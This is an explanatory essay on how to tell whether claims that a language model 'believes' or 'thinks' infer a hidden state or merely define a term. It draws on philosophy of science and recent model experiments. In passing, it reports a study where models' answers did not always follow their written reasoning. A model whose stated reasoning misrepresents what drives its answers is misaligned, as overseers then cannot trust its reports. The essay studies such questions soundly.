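# Measuring a hidden mental state or defining one: how to judge claims that a language model believes or thinks

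## Two ways to say that a model believes something

A language model is a computer program that continues text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Suppose somebody asks a language model about the capital of Australia in ten different ways. For example, they ask it to name the capital, to choose between Sydney and Canberra, and to say whether it is true or false that Sydney is the capital. They also ask in French. All ten answers are consistent with Canberra being the capital.

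Two researchers read the transcripts and both write, "The model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia," but they are making different claims.

One of them means the sentence as an explanation. She supposes that the model carries into each of the ten exchanges a state that represents Canberra as the capital, and that this state produced the answers. If she is right, the state should also affect the model's answers to other questions. For example, the model should answer Canberra when asked which city in Australia has the Japanese embassy, even though that question doesn't mention capitals. Her colleague defines "the model believes p" in his paper to mean that the model answers p to these ten questions. The model did so, which makes his sentence true, but the sentence doesn't explain the answers and isn't meant to.

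Suppose the model answers the embassy question with "Sydney". The transcripts were read correctly and the ten answers still stand, but the inference is now in doubt. Perhaps the model has nothing that works like an opinion about cities, and it repeats "capital", "Australia" and "Canberra" together under any wording because they appeared together so often in its training text. One bad answer does not settle the matter. She could reply that the model has the capital right and only lacks the fact that embassies are in capitals, but she would then have to check that. Her colleague's definition is unaffected, because the embassy question was not among the ten. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the model never gave those ten answers. The critic could still call the definition too narrow to be of interest or likely to mislead, but that is a complaint about its usefulness.

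The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) made this distinction for theories of animal learning and gave criteria for it. They wrote that once a term refers to an inner process as well as to the observed regularities, the theory "could be false even if the empirical relations hold".

A correct answer about the embassy would not prove the inference either, because other explanations also predict it. For example, a hidden instruction might have told the model to play a geography teacher. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) addresses this possibility with follow-up questions whose answers should differ depending on whether the assistant believes its earlier claim or merely states it. A grader marks each answer as consistent with belief, inconsistent with it, hedged or incoherent. These questions are a harder test than an eleventh rewording, but a model that stayed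 in character while playing a role would pass them too.

Definitions can lead to predictions, just as inferences can. The colleague could widen his definition so that "believes p" means that the model would answer p under any rewording. His sentence would then also apply to rewordings outside the ten transcripts, and an eleventh could show that the model does not fit the definition. He would still be describing a pattern in the answers, without claiming anything about what produces it.

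### What there is to observe in a language model

The program cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of Australia is" it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.03. A routine picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The calculation then runs again on the longer text. A three-paragraph answer takes several hundred rounds. The printed answer is therefore only one sample, and it contains less information than the probabilities used to produce it.

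Researchers who run a model on their own machines can read those probabilities directly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, did so with six models in an experiment about a coin. They gave each model evidence about the coin, then recorded both the probability it assigned to heads as the next outcome in the sequence and its stated estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses. An ideal reasoner would give the same figure both times. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, did not. After it read a written-out record of 64 tosses, its next-outcome probability followed the proportion of heads in the record with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means that it follows fully. Across the three smaller models, the slope for the stated estimate lay between 0.02 and 0.32. A researcher who is defining belief can choose either reading, but one who is inferring a belief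 has to account for both.

A model can give the same answer in two cases and still respond differently to new evidence. Li and colleagues compared cases where the evidence came as a full record of coin tosses with cases where it came as a summary of the counts, matched so that the model's current estimate was the same. When they added the same sixteen new tosses to each, the two estimates moved apart in five of the six models, by factors of 1.6 to 2.5, although an ideal reasoner would treat a record and its counts as the same evidence. "The model believes that the coin is fair" would have correctly described the answer before the new tosses in both cases, but not how that answer would change.

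A model turns input tokens into probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, called activations, are thousands of numbers for each token at each layer, and anyone who runs the model can save or change them. Li and colleagues took the average difference between the activations for records with 75% heads and those for records with 25% heads. They added this difference to the activations while the model was reading another record, and the model's prediction shifted accordingly. In the two models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), sixteen new tosses eliminated the shift, but a neutral passage of the same length about a town library did not.

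Researchers can look inside a model by examining its activations, but these are numbers with no labels to show what they represent. A researcher who calls some pattern among them a belief is still either proposing an explanation of the model's behaviour or deciding what to call the pattern.

Many current models write out their work on a problem before they answer. This text is usually called chain of thought, but "written reasoning" is more neutral, which is useful because researchers dispute the text's status. The program produces it token by token, like any other output, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so written reasoning can change the answer that follows. It had a large effect in the coin experiment, where Li and colleagues measured how many new tosses a model's existing estimate was worth. For an estimate based on 64 tosses, the correct figure is 64. Across nine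 models, the measured figure ranged from 20 to 53 when the evidence was a record and from 9 to 151 when it was a summary. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the figure was between 58 and 67 for both forms of evidence. The answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong. Whether written reasoning counts as thinking is a separate question, and people who answer it may again be either inferring something or defining the term.

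### Latent variables and their indicators

The researcher who explains the ten answers in the Canberra case by an inner state is treating the belief as a latent variable and each answer as an indicator of it. Social scientists use the term "latent variable" for a quantity, such as anxiety or mathematical ability, that nobody observes. They estimate it from its indicators, which are the observed quantities it is supposed to explain. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same approach to language models, using benchmark scores as indicators of a capability that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly.

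An indicator is fallible. Each answer reflects the supposed belief, but also the wording of the question and chance. Asking ten questions helps because quirks of wording should differ from one question to the next while the belief stays the same. Agreement across wordings is therefore evidence of the belief, and it isn't guaranteed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave a single consistent answer across paraphrases for about 70% to 85% of benchmark questions, and two to four different answers for the rest.

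Under this scheme, an inference can also fail. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, estimate one degree of belief from a model's responses to some of sixteen prompts and check whether it predicts the responses to the others. It predicts them well for capable models and much less well for weaker ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets out a test of whether the probabilities a model states are the beliefs behind its choices. If the choices carry information about the true outcome that the stated probabilities lack, then no roughly rational chooser could have held those probabilities as beliefs and chosen that way. In that case, the claim that the stated probabilities measure the model's beliefs fails, although it is still true that the model stated them.

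### Definitions by decree and by procedure

The colleague's sentence rests on a stipulative definition, a decision about what a word will mean in a given text. Such a definition need not match earlier usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. The definition guarantees that raimexes are rational, but not that any exist. A stipulation should not establish new facts about anything else, so deciding to call ten matching answers a belief adds nothing to what anyone knows about the model.

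His definition is also operational, meaning that it identifies the concept with the result of a stated procedure, here asking ten particular questions and comparing the answers. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who had practical reasons for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. Einstein's relativity had also shaken him. Physicists had relied on Newton's idea of an absolute time that flows evenly by itself until experiments found nothing that matched it.

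In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) proposed to rule out such embarrassments by defining each concept as the procedure used to measure it. "We mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", he wrote. The length of a house lot, for example, is what one gets by laying a rod along it end over end and counting. No later discovery can contradict a concept defined this way, because the concept covers only the outcome of the measurement. Bridgman accepted that a different procedure then makes a different concept. Astronomers cannot lay rods to a star, so strictly speaking their "length" needs another name. By the same rule, replacing even one of the ten questions changes the meaning of "believes".

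Few people now hold the doctrine in this form, and Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his slogan, taken out of context, went too far. One objection applies directly to claims about language models. If a procedure defines a concept, nobody can meaningfully ask whether it measures the concept correctly, because it is valid automatically. A researcher who has defined belief as ten matching answers cannot then report as a finding that the ten questions are a good test of belief. Later psychologists used operational definitions more modestly, as provisional statements of which observations they would count as signs of the thing they were studying. Used that way, the ten answers are treated as a sign of belief, and researchers can test whether they are one.

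### Resistance and the electron

MacCorquodale and Meehl used electricity to illustrate each kind of claim. Saying that a wire has a resistance of 5 ohms describes how current depends on voltage; for example, 10 volts will drive 2 amperes through it. Given the readings, there is no further question whether the resistance is really there. Whether the term is useful still depends on the facts. In an ordinary wire at a steady temperature, the ratio of volts to amperes stays about the same at different voltages, so a single number sums up many measurements. If the ratio varied at random, resistance would be just as well defined, but nobody would use the term.

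The electron is different because physicists use the word to mean a particle with a charge and a mass, not just the instrument readings from which they infer it. The readings could therefore all be accurate even if electrons did not exist.

A definition can include a factual assumption that nobody intended. MacCorquodale and Meehl give the example of electric current, which can be measured by how much silver it deposits from a solution or by how far it deflects a needle. Anyone who defines "amount of current" by both procedures assumes that they agree, which only experiment can show. Similarly, a researcher who defines a model's belief by both the probability it states and the bets it accepts assumes that these two measures agree.

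Both kinds of claim are legitimate. Physics needs defined quantities such as resistance and inferred entities such as electrons. The mistake is to present one kind of claim as the other. Someone who defines belief as ten matching answers and then announces the discovery that models have beliefs has reported a definition as a finding, and readers will trust the model about embassies without evidence. A researcher makes the opposite mistake by inferring an inner state and then, when a counterexample appears, saying that "belief" was only ever shorthand for the answers. This protects the claim from the counterexample but gives up the explanation that made it worth arguing about.

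The slip is unusually easy to make with language models. They learned from human writing, so they fluently produce phrases such as "I think" and "I believe". Developers add labels too, calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking". People interpret these words as they would if they described a person, and infer a range of related abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out this risk for "reasoning" in particular. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls the result "measurement phantoms", meaning regularities in language that researchers have mistaken for psychological traits.

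## How to tell which kind of claim is being made

The two researchers in the Canberra case wrote the same sentence, so a reader can't tell from the wording which kind of claim each is making. The difference shows in what each researcher concludes from the sentence and what would make each withdraw it. Finding this out takes some work, because authors rarely say which kind they mean, and some have not decided.

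### Three marks of an intervening variable

MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed the name "intervening variable" for a term like resistance, which only groups observed quantities, and "hypothetical construct" for a term like electron, which refers to something supposed to exist but not observed. An intervening variable has three marks. First, it can be stated without words that go beyond the observed laws. Second, statements about it are true if and only if those laws hold, so anyone who accepts the laws has accepted the statements too. Third, its value comes from grouping terms in the laws. MacCorquodale and Meehl were less sure of the third mark than of the other two, but they could think of no exceptions.

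Their main example is "habit strength", from the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of learning. Suppose a rat gets food for responding to a signal. In Hull's theory, the strength of the response depends on the number of rewarded trials (N), the amount of the reward (w), the delay before it comes (t) and the interval between the signal and the response (t′). Experimenters vary one of these at a time, hold the others fixed and fit a curve to the results. Hull multiplied the curves together:

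$$\text{habit strength} = M\,(1-e^{-kw})\;e^{-jt}\;e^{-ut'}\;(1-e^{-iN})$$

M is the upper limit, and k, j, u and i are constants that come from the data. The last bracket describes the effect of practice. If i is 0.1, the bracket comes to 0.63 after ten rewarded trials and 0.86 after twenty, so each trial adds less than the one before.

Habit strength exists only in the sense that Hull's law holds. If the measured response is proportional to habit strength, as Hull assumed, one can multiply out the formula, drop the name and predict the response directly from N, w, t and t′. One can also group the four factors in 15 different ways and name each group without changing the predictions. To illustrate this, MacCorquodale and Meehl call the last bracket "cumulative reinforcement". Asking whether cumulative reinforcement is real can only mean asking whether responses depend on practice in the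 way the curve describes. It would be meaningless to accept the measurements but deny that habit strength exists, although one might find it an inconvenient quantity.

The kinetic theory of gases has none of the three marks. The observed law here is that at a fixed temperature the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant, PV = K. The theory explains this by supposing that a gas consists of tiny particles that bounce off the walls of the container. Suppose there are n particles of mass m, far apart, perfectly elastic and without any attraction to one another, and let v² be the average of their squared speeds. Mechanics then gives

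$$PV = \tfrac{1}{3}\,n\,m\,v^2$$

Since mv²/2 does not change while the temperature stays the same, the right-hand side is constant, which is the observed law.

The derivation cannot be reversed to get from K to the particles. A measured value of K fits a few heavy particles or many light ones, and it does not show that particles exist, so a chemist could accept every pressure reading and still deny them without contradicting herself. The letters m and v have no meaning until somebody says in words that small particles exist and that m is the mass of one of them.

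Whether a claim uses formulas or words doesn't settle whether it assumes a hidden entity, as MacCorquodale and Meehl's examples show. Hull measured "inhibition" in a unit that he defined by its effect on responding, but his accompanying text describes an inhibitory substance that the bloodstream carries away. One can keep the equation and reject the substance. B. F. Skinner called emotion a "state of the organism" and gave no equation for it. He specified the state only by the stimuli that produce it and by its effects on responses, so it still counts as an intervening variable. The word "state" added only that the conditions were internal. Likewise, a paper on language models may mention an "internal state" without claiming anything beyond the outputs, and a paper full of formulas may claim a good deal more.

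### Replacing the word by its definition

Logicians have a stricter account of what a definition may do, which leads to a test that anyone can do on paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional account requires a stipulative definition to be eliminable and conservative. Eliminable means that every sentence containing the new word has an equivalent sentence without it. Conservative means that any conclusion that doesn't contain the new word, and can be proved using the definition, can also be proved without the definition.

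Suppose we define "G" as "greater than 3 and less than 10". Then "7 is G" means "7 is greater than 3 and less than 10", and a mathematician who uses G can't prove anything about 7 that she couldn't prove without it.

Under the traditional account, a word and its definition can replace each other in any sentence. A reader can therefore test an argument about a model by replacing the mental word with its stated definition throughout and checking whether the conclusion still follows. For example, the colleague in the Canberra case might write, "The model believes that Canberra is the capital, so it will address a letter to the Australian government to Canberra." After the replacement, this becomes "The model answered Canberra to these ten questions, so it will address a letter to the Australian government to Canberra."

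The conclusion may well be true, but it no longer follows without the added premise that a model which gives an answer to these ten questions will also use that answer in other tasks. The colleague can test this premise. If he finds good evidence for it, his argument works with or without the word "believes". If he has no evidence, he was relying on the ordinary meaning of "believes", which his definition had set aside, to reach his conclusion.

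Often the author has not defined the mental word, so there is no definition to substitute for it. The word then has its ordinary meaning or names something the author has inferred. Such a word may still be legitimate. Philosophers once tried to reduce sentences about theoretical entities to sentences about observations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes those reductions as difficult, if not impossible, to sustain. But anyone who uses a mental word this way needs evidence that the thing it names exists, and a definition does not provide that evidence.

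### Asking what would make it false

Another test is to ask the author what observation would make the claim false. If only an error in the record could, such as a miscounted transcript or a faulty clock, the author is applying a definition. If something could count against the claim even when the record is entirely correct, as the embassy answer did, the author is making an inference. If no observation could count against it, the sentence is either the definition itself or empty, and no prediction follows from it.

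The best time to ask is before a counterexample turns up, while the author still has no reason to prefer one reading.

### Four sentences to sort

Chat programs tell users, in effect, "it thought for 40 seconds". As a report on the program, this sentence passes all the tests for a definition. It means that the program generated text for 40 seconds before the answer began. The figure is the difference between two clock readings, so only a timing mistake could make the sentence false.

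If "thought" means only "generated text before the answer", then "It thought for 40 seconds, so the question was hard" becomes "It generated text for 40 seconds before the answer, so the question was hard". This does not follow, because the time also depends on the machine's speed. At 50 tokens a second, a machine generates 2,000 tokens in 40 seconds. A machine twice as fast would generate the same text in 20 seconds, but the question would be just as hard.

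Counting tokens instead of seconds removes the effect of the machine's speed, but researchers still have to show that length tracks difficulty. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to calling this text "thinking", partly because the word has encouraged researchers to treat the text's length as a measure of difficulty or effort. They point out that the full text from DeepSeek's R1 model often runs for pages even on simple problems. They also observe that researchers have celebrated methods that lengthen the text as "learning to reason" and methods that shorten it as learning to reason efficiently. Both judgements can be right, since a student may first learn to work through a problem and later learn to do it briefly. But if longer and shorter texts can both show better thinking, length alone cannot measure it, and anyone who uses the word has to say what else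 would show an improvement.

Suppose a doctor gives a language model a patient's notes and it replies "probable chronic kidney disease". She says the model believes the patient has kidney disease, and concludes that it will not recommend ibuprofen, a painkiller that can harm damaged kidneys. She has not defined "believes", so the only thing we can substitute for it is what the model wrote. Her argument then becomes that the model wrote "probable chronic kidney disease" and will therefore not recommend ibuprofen. That argument is weak, because the model may have copied the phrase from an old letter in the notes.

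If she relies on the conclusion anyway, she is inferring a state that affects more than the reply she read. Evidence could then count against her claim even though the model did give that reply. For example, the model might recommend ibuprofen for this patient, although in other conversations it advises against ibuprofen for people with kidney disease. A blood test that showed healthy kidneys would not count against her claim, because it would show only that the model's belief, if it had one, was false. If she only meant to report the reply, she could write "the model answered kidney disease" without losing any meaning.

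The claim "It knew its answer before writing the reasoning" is about a moment before the model had written anything. In the transcript, the reasoning comes before the answer, and reading it can't show what was already settled when the reasoning began. On any ordinary understanding of the claim, then, someone who makes it is inferring a hidden state.

A researcher can turn the claim that a model "knew its answer" before reasoning into a definition. She might make the model answer right after reading the question, and say that it knew if this answer matches the one it gives after reasoning in at least nine runs out of ten. Another researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen label from activations, and say that the model knew if the probe can predict its final answer from activations recorded before the reasoning starts. Both definitions are legitimate, though they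 may give different results for the same model.

People usually want to conclude from this sentence that the reasoning was for show. Under the first definition, their evidence would be that the model gives the same answer when it has to answer at once. But someone who guesses that 17 times 6 is 102 and then works it out on paper also gets the same answer twice, and she might have dropped the guess if the working had come out differently. Testing whether the reasoning was for show would require altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. In the coin experiment by Li and colleagues, the answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong, so the writing was not for show. That result doesn't establish whether the model had an answer at the start and gave it up.

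The sentence "by belief we mean the same answer on at least 8 of 10 neutral prompts" is explicitly a definition. No observation could make the definition false, but an observation could show that a claim applying it to a model is false. For example, a model that gives the same answer on only seven of the ten prompts does not have the belief in this sense.

A reader can eliminate the word "belief" only if "neutral" can be explained without it. The author can do this by printing the ten prompts or giving a rule for choosing them, for example that a prompt must contain no hint of the asker's opinion. If "neutral" instead means "unlikely to push the model away from what it believes", the definition is circular, and the author is relying on a notion of belief that the ten answers do not provide.

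A definition that passes every test can still be a poor one. Suppose a program counts as having a belief about a yes-or-no question when it gives the same answer to at least eight of ten prompts. A program that answers by tossing a fair coin would then have a "belief" about roughly one question in nine, because the same side comes up at least eight times in 112 of the 1,024 possible outcomes of ten tosses. This follows from the definition and is not a mistake, but it is a good reason to require more prompts or a higher threshold.

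### Names that gather properties

The most common mistake is to introduce a mental word as a label and later give it causal properties without saying so. MacCorquodale and Meehl illustrate this with libido in psychoanalysis. A writer may reasonably introduce it as a general term for basic strivings, or for the set of sexual needs. Some pages later, the writer says that libido flows, gets dammed up, returns to earlier channels and sticks to things. In one of Freud's earlier views, its energy turned into anxiety. The explanations now depend on these properties, although the original definition included none of them.

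MacCorquodale and Meehl have two objections to libido, and neither is that it is unobservable, since that would also rule out much of modern science. First, the writers never stated openly that something with these properties exists, and added each property when a puzzling case required it. Second, once the claim is stated, other knowledge makes it hard to believe, because the nervous system has no pipes with fluid in them. MacCorquodale and Meehl argue that a hypothetical construct should be compatible with what is known at the next level down, which for psychology is the study of nerves. They admit that this involves guessing about future discoveries, since some unknown process in nervous tissue might follow the same pattern as the supposed fluid. That would be enough to save the theory, whatever its author had pictured.

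For a language model, the next level down is the program and its arithmetic. Suppose someone says a model replied curtly because it still resents an insult from yesterday's conversation. If the program keeps nothing between conversations, and nobody has retrained the model since, the resentment could not have been stored anywhere. An explanation that appeals to something earlier in the same conversation avoids this problem, because the earlier text is part of the input.

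In artificial intelligence, the fault has often begun with the names programmers gave to parts of their programs. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made fun of these "wishful mnemonics", as he called them, in a short paper, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Ireson-Paine, in a summary also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes them as names for what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does, and adds that McDermott admitted to using them himself.

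*Wishful Mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a passage by McDermott about a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. McDermott wrote that this researcher is begging the question until proven innocent, and that the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

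Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* recounts an example in which programs stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. The nodes had nothing inside them. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program contains only the information that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive. If the other names are also replaced with arbitrary symbols, the result is G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell that it was about happiness.

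McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" leaves open that a loop called UNDERSTAND might deserve its name. Ireson-Paine goes further and claims that such a program will never understand language as a person does. This prediction about programs may be true, but nothing about the choice of names supports it.

Training set the numbers in modern language models, and people then used mental words to name kinds of output or patterns of activations. No programmer wrote a loop called UNDERSTAND. If Kambhampati and colleagues are right, the term "reasoning trace" has nevertheless taken on extra properties, much as "libido" did. They say the term led people to expect the text to be readable, so DeepSeek gave R1 extra training to make it mix English and Chinese less. They say it also led people to assume that the text and the answer are closely connected, so people were surprised when a developer's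 study found that answers did not always reflect the text.

Their oddest example is Searchformer, a model trained on records of a search algorithm called A*. Its developers claimed that it became "more optimal" than A* because it produced shorter records, although A* is provably optimal for the kind of search it performs. Kambhampati and colleagues use the neutral term "derivational trace" for such records. Their position paper draws partly on their own work, but their objection to Searchformer doesn't depend on an experiment, because the length of a search's record doesn't determine whether it found the best route.

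Phil Agre, whom *Wishful Mnemonics* also quotes, argued in 1997 that AI research aimed in practice to build systems whose workings people could describe with words such as "planning" and "reasoning". He did not think that researchers were consciously deceiving anyone. If a critic disliked their formal version of reasoning, they would invite him to build a system with his own. In doing so, they treated "reasoning" as a word that each researcher may define, but Agre also noted that the vagueness of such words made the methods seem more widely applicable than they were.

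McDermott's renaming does not require a definition, so it is useful where substitution is not. A physicist could write "G1073" for "electron" throughout a textbook and keep the charge, the mass and every prediction, because physicists have stated those properties. But if the doctor writes that the model has a G1073 about kidney disease, nothing follows about ibuprofen until she adds what a G1073 does. She might add that it lasts from one question to the next, and that it combines with what the model has learned about drugs to change what it recommends. She can test both claims by asking the model, later in the same conversation, what the patient should take for a headache.

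## How to define a mental term without smuggling in a finding

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a talk about how language models make medical decisions. The speaker first inferred a model's preferences from its reported beliefs and its decisions. An audience member interrupted to ask, "Why must you use the word beliefs?" and said it wasn't clear that language models have beliefs like people do. The speaker answered that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent.

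Both may have been right, but no one in the room learned from either point how a model would treat a patient. The speaker could have replied, "I'm using 'the model's belief' to mean the probability it states when we ask for one." The critic might still have disliked the word, but the speaker could have gone on to the results.

### When a definition is enough

A definition is useful when a dispute about "real" belief would hold up work that doesn't depend on the outcome, or when nobody has an accepted theory of the state. A researcher inferring a hidden state needs some account of what the state does, because otherwise she can't say which observations it should explain. Researchers have no agreed account for language models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes about these systems to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition.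 Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, found that research on how models represent beliefs internally had no unified theoretical foundation. They proposed conditions that a representation must meet to count as "belief-like", which other researchers could test for without waiting for an agreed theory.

A decision about a language model often depends only on its behaviour. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days and wants a chatbot to tell customers so. The shop needs to know whether the chatbot says "30 days" however customers ask, even when they insist that the period is 60. If it does so in a large enough test, the shop can use it, whatever anyone discovers about its inner states.

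The shop may also want the chatbot to approve refunds by itself. A chatbot that outputs "30 days" might still approve a refund on day 45, so the shop would have to test refunds as well and widen its definition. At some point the shop will have to rely on the chatbot in situations unlike any it has tested, and it will need a reason beyond the definition to expect the same behaviour there.

The seminar speaker was in this position but hadn't said so. Suppose a model states a 30% chance that a patient has an infection and recommends treatment. If the model acts on that figure and weighs the harms, it treats missing an infection as at least 2.3 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, because 0.3 times the first harm must be at least 0.7 times the second. But if its choice depended on a probability of 60%, the same recommendation would show only that it treats a missed infection as at least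 0.67 times as bad. Defining belief as the stated probability does not establish that the model acted on it. The speaker needed evidence that it did, and the critic would have done better to ask for that evidence.

### Carnap's four standards

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave standards for judging definitions of this kind in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. His example was "fish". In an older everyday sense, a fish was any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists introduced a narrower concept that excludes whales. Earlier speakers were not mistaken in calling whales fish, but zoologists could make more true generalizations about the narrower group.

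Carnap first required the new concept to be similar to the old one. It should apply in most of the cases where people used the old concept, though he allowed considerable differences. He also required exactness, meaning explicit rules for using the new concept, and fruitfulness, meaning that the concept figures in many general statements, such as scientific laws. He ranked simplicity last, as a way to choose between candidates that do equally well on the other three criteria.

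Suppose a researcher says that a model believes p if p is its most probable reply to one particular prompt. This definition is exact and simple, but it will predict little if the reply changes with the wording. Requiring the same answer on at least 8 of 10 neutral prompts is slightly more complicated but closer to ordinary belief, because people who believe something usually say so however they are asked. The second definition is more fruitful if models that meet it also behave alike in other ways, which an experiment can test. Evidence can therefore help us choose a definition, even though it can't prove that belief consists of matching answers.

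### How Turing replaced a question

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He thought it absurd to let ordinary usage fix the meaning of the words, because an opinion poll could then answer the question. He replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played.

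Turing did not use Carnap's standards, but they fit what he did. The game resembles the original question because conversation can touch on almost any subject, and typing hides the voice and looks that he considered irrelevant. He conceded that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person and lose for that reason, so losing would show little about whether it thinks. He called the original question too meaningless to deserve discussion, so he was not offering success at the game as a discovery about thinking.

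The new question is more exact than the old one, but less exact than people often suppose. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, but he never made this prediction a pass mark.

Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes the resulting confusion. Some people hold that language models have passed the test and infer that they show signs of thinking. Others accept that the models passed but deny that they are intelligent, and still others deny that they passed. A fixed pass mark would help settle only whether the models passed. People who agree that they did but disagree about thinking need a premise that connects the test to thinking in the ordinary sense, which Turing had changed the question to avoid having to find.

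### Two definitions of one word

Anyone who defines electric current both by how much silver it deposits and by how far it deflects a needle assumes that the two measurements agree. Carnap explained the logic of this in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), while looking for a way to define words such as "soluble". Suppose "soluble" means "if someone puts it in water, it dissolves". In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is not met, so a wooden match that burned up before anyone put it in water would be soluble under this definition.

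Carnap's solution was to state the test first: if someone puts a thing in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. He called this a reduction sentence. It gives "soluble" a meaning only for things that undergo the test, so it doesn't settle whether the burnt match was soluble. Carnap called words of this kind "dispositional concepts", and MacCorquodale and Meehl applied the term to electrical resistance.

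Let C mean "the current is one ampere". One can test this by passing the current through a silver solution (T₁) and checking whether 1.118 milligrams of silver build up each second (R₁). One can also pass it through a coil around a magnetic needle (T₂) and check whether the needle turns to a certain mark (R₂). The two reduction sentences are

$$T_1 \rightarrow (C \leftrightarrow R_1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_2 \rightarrow (C \leftrightarrow R_2)$$

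Each sentence by itself is conservative: it implies nothing new about silver or needles. Together, however, they imply

$$(T_1 \wedge T_2) \rightarrow (R_1 \leftrightarrow R_2)$$

The remaining claim, which no longer includes the letter C, is that the silver and the needle will give the same result whenever somebody uses both. An experiment could refute it.

They do agree for a steady current, and so does a third procedure, which measures how much the wire heats up. The three no longer agree for alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The silver that builds up in one half of the cycle comes off again in the other, and an ordinary needle hardly moves, but the wire still gets hot. Engineers therefore distinguish the average current, which is zero in this case, from the root-mean-square current, which measures the heating.

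A researcher can run into the same trouble with belief. Suppose she adopts two rules. If someone asks a model how probable p is, its degree of belief in p is the figure it states. If someone offers it tickets that pay one dollar when p is true, its degree of belief is the most it will pay for one, in dollars. Together the rules imply that a model that states 0.9 will pay up to 90 cents. If a model states 0.9 but will pay at most 60 cents, the rules cannot both hold for it, so the researcher has made a false claim about the model when she thought she was only defining a word.

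Her next step depends on the cause. If a developer trained the model to refuse all gambling, it would buy no ticket at any price, on p or on its opposite, and the betting rule would give both a probability of zero. In that case, she could replace the tickets with a choice that involves no gambling, such as which of two patients to treat first.

If the gap persists, she can split the word as the engineers did, and write "answer-belief" for the stated figures and "bet-belief" for the prices. In the coin experiment by Li and colleagues, the smaller models' next-outcome probabilities followed the evidence much more closely than their stated estimates did, and using one word for both would have hidden that result. If she instead treats both figures as indicators of one belief, she has to explain the gap.

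### Stars, prefixes and plain labels

Some philosophers keep the mental word but mark it to show they are using it in a special sense. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel writes "belief*", a device he introduced in 2023, for a sense of belief that leaves out consciousness. He counts conscious experience as part of belief in the full sense, and he expects no agreement soon on whether machines are conscious.

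A language model believes* p if it consistently outputs p when someone asks, and often does so when p matters to something else it is writing. It must rarely deny p or claim not to know it, and must commonly draw simple conclusions from p and its other beliefs* when they matter to the text. This behavior must stay fairly stable unless evidence against p turns up.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. In his view, models of that time lacked a belief* about which element it is, though they may have had a belief* that Paris is the capital of France. A later model that answers consistently could have both beliefs* under the same definition.

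Because the conditions mention the model's other beliefs*, a reader cannot replace the word with its definition one belief at a time. She has to propose a whole set of claims and check how well the set fits. Schwitzgebel also sets no thresholds for "consistently" or "rarely". He regards this vagueness as an advantage, because an attribution need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. A nurse who wants to know whether a robot knows* which drawer the pills are in can do without exact thresholds, but two laboratories that want to compare their models would have to agree on them first.

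Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, marks his new term with the prefix "quasi-", where Schwitzgebel uses a star. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition: a system has a quasi-belief that p if one can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing p, "according to an appropriate interpretation scheme". Chalmers offers this condition only as the meaning of a new word, whereas interpretationists offer it as a theory of what belief is. His earlier *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a broader family of "generalized propositional attitudes", partly to sidestep debates about whether AI systems have minds. These would include map-like representations, which are not structured like sentences.

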